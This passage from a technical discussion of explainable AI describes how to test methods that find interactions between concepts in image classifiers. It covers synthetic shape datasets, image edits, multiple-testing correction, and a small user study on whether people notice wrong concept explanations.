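It starts with images whose interactions are known. Elements is a suitable generator because it takes only 0.004 seconds per image. Each image should contain a single shape, since a striped square next to a plain triangle would otherwise count as having both "stripes" and "triangle". Write a for stripes, b for triangle and u for a small white dot that appears exactly when both are present. The tester creates three datasets and draws each label at random with these log-odds:

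| Dataset | Log-odds of the class | Correct I for a and b |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | −2 + 2a + 2b | 0 |
| Interaction | −2 + a + b + 2ab | 2 |
| Decoy | −2 + 4u | 0 if the network uses only the dot |

The interaction I has a definite size when the label is drawn at random with probabilities that depend on the concepts. If the concepts fully determined the label, the logits could keep growing during training, and no particular value of I would be correct.

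A network may not learn what the tester planted. In the decoy dataset, it might learn the dot, the combination of stripes and triangle, or some of both, and only images that separate the dot from the combination can show which. Before running the discovery method, the tester shows the trained network images with stripes, a triangle, both or neither, each with and without the dot, and computes I from its logits as the target for the method.

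The tester then runs the discovery method without giving it any information about the pair. The method should rank stripes and triangle near the top in the second dataset and report nothing in the first. In the decoy dataset, it should report the pair only if the network combines the two. The tester also repeats the search with random directions in place of the discovered concepts. If the random directions produce equally strong interactions, the original result is weak evidence about the concepts.

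The tester then repeats the analysis, for example with five networks that differ only in their starting weights and five dictionaries for each network, and matches concepts across dictionaries by the images that activate them. An interaction that appears in only one of a network's five dictionaries probably depends on that dictionary. An interaction that appears in all of one network's dictionaries but not in the other networks may well be real, because networks trained on the same data can learn different interactions, as Ren and colleagues found for tabular data.

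With real photographs, the correct answer isn't known in advance, so the main evidence comes from intervening on both concepts. The analyst edits each photograph to produce all four combinations of the two concepts being present or absent, changes nothing else, and computes the interaction I from the logits. She also checks that each edit leaves the scores of other concepts unchanged, and makes edits of similar size elsewhere in the image for comparison. Editing the image is safer than moving activations along concept vectors that may be entangled, although poor edits can also distort the network's output.

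A computer can test every pair this way if the edits are automatic. *How does this interaction affect me?* (2020) measures all pairs of features in a fixed context. It squares each interaction, which is useful for ranking but hides the sign.

The last step is to account for the number of pairs. If none of CUB's 6,216 pairs of attributes interacted and the analyst tested each at the usual 5% level, about 311 would appear significant for a single class. *UNMASK* (2026), which looks for misleading shortcuts in text classifiers, deals with a similar problem by using separate data for discovery and validation, and by applying the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to the discoveries. This procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which

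k-th smallest p-value ≤ k × 0.05 / m,

and accepts the first k results. To accept 20 of the 6,216 pairs, the twentieth p-value must be no higher than 0.00016. On average, at most 5% of the accepted results should then be false, although the guarantee depends on how the tests are related, and pairs that share a concept are not independent.

*UNMASK* also sets a minimum effect size. This makes sense for interactions too, because with enough images even a negligible one becomes statistically significant. None of these checks protects against a missing concept. The false interaction between cap and breast would have a tiny p-value in any sample, and only the edited images would show that it is false.

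If a method fails on generated shapes such as striped triangles, there is little reason to trust its results on photographs. Success is weaker evidence that it works on photographs, because their concepts are often not as clean and separate as those in generated shapes.

### Whether people notice a wrong relation

Such tests would matter less if people could recognise a wrong explanation by looking at it. Müller (2025), in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, studied whether they can, using 33 participants and 60 images of people near railway tracks. An AI had supposedly classified each scene as dangerous or not, but Müller had created all of its answers and explanations by hand. Each explanation consisted of five snippets from other images, supposedly showing what the AI had seen. The participants rated the AI's performance from 0 to 100.

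The snippets could differ from the scene in what the person was doing or in the person's position relative to the tracks, for example whether the person was walking on them or away from them.

| Explanation | Relation to tracks | Action | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | Correct | Correct | 62.8 |
| Generalisation | Correct | Varied | 54.8 |
| Wrong action | Correct | Same wrong action | 56.6 |
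| Wrong relation | Varied | Correct | 39.9 |
| Irrelevant | None | Varied | 31.9 |

All the differences were significant except the one between generalisations and wrong actions. Participants clearly objected when the snippets got the relation wrong. But they did not give the AI credit for generalising across actions, although Müller had expected them to prefer this to a consistent mistake. When they described the snippets in their own words, they mentioned the relation to the tracks in 77% of cases and the action in only 39%.

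Participants' sensitivity to errors in the explanations also depended on whether they agreed with the AI. When they agreed that a scene was dangerous, the rating fell from 90.8 for precise explanations to 65.9 for explanations with wrong relations. When they thought a scene was dangerous but the AI had called it safe, the ratings were 33.1 and 23.0, which was not a significant difference. An answer they thought was wrong had already lowered the rating so much that the explanation had little further effect. The ratings combine opinions of the answer and the explanation, so they do not directly measure how many errors people noticed.

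The study is small, and its errors were easy to see because position relative to the tracks is an obvious thing to check when judging danger. Bogani and colleagues also found that seeing the concepts could help people catch a model's mistakes, but their model only added concepts up. A false interaction offers no such visual clue. The black cap and the yellow breast are both in the photograph, as the explanation claims, and nothing in the photograph shows that the network is using the eye ring.
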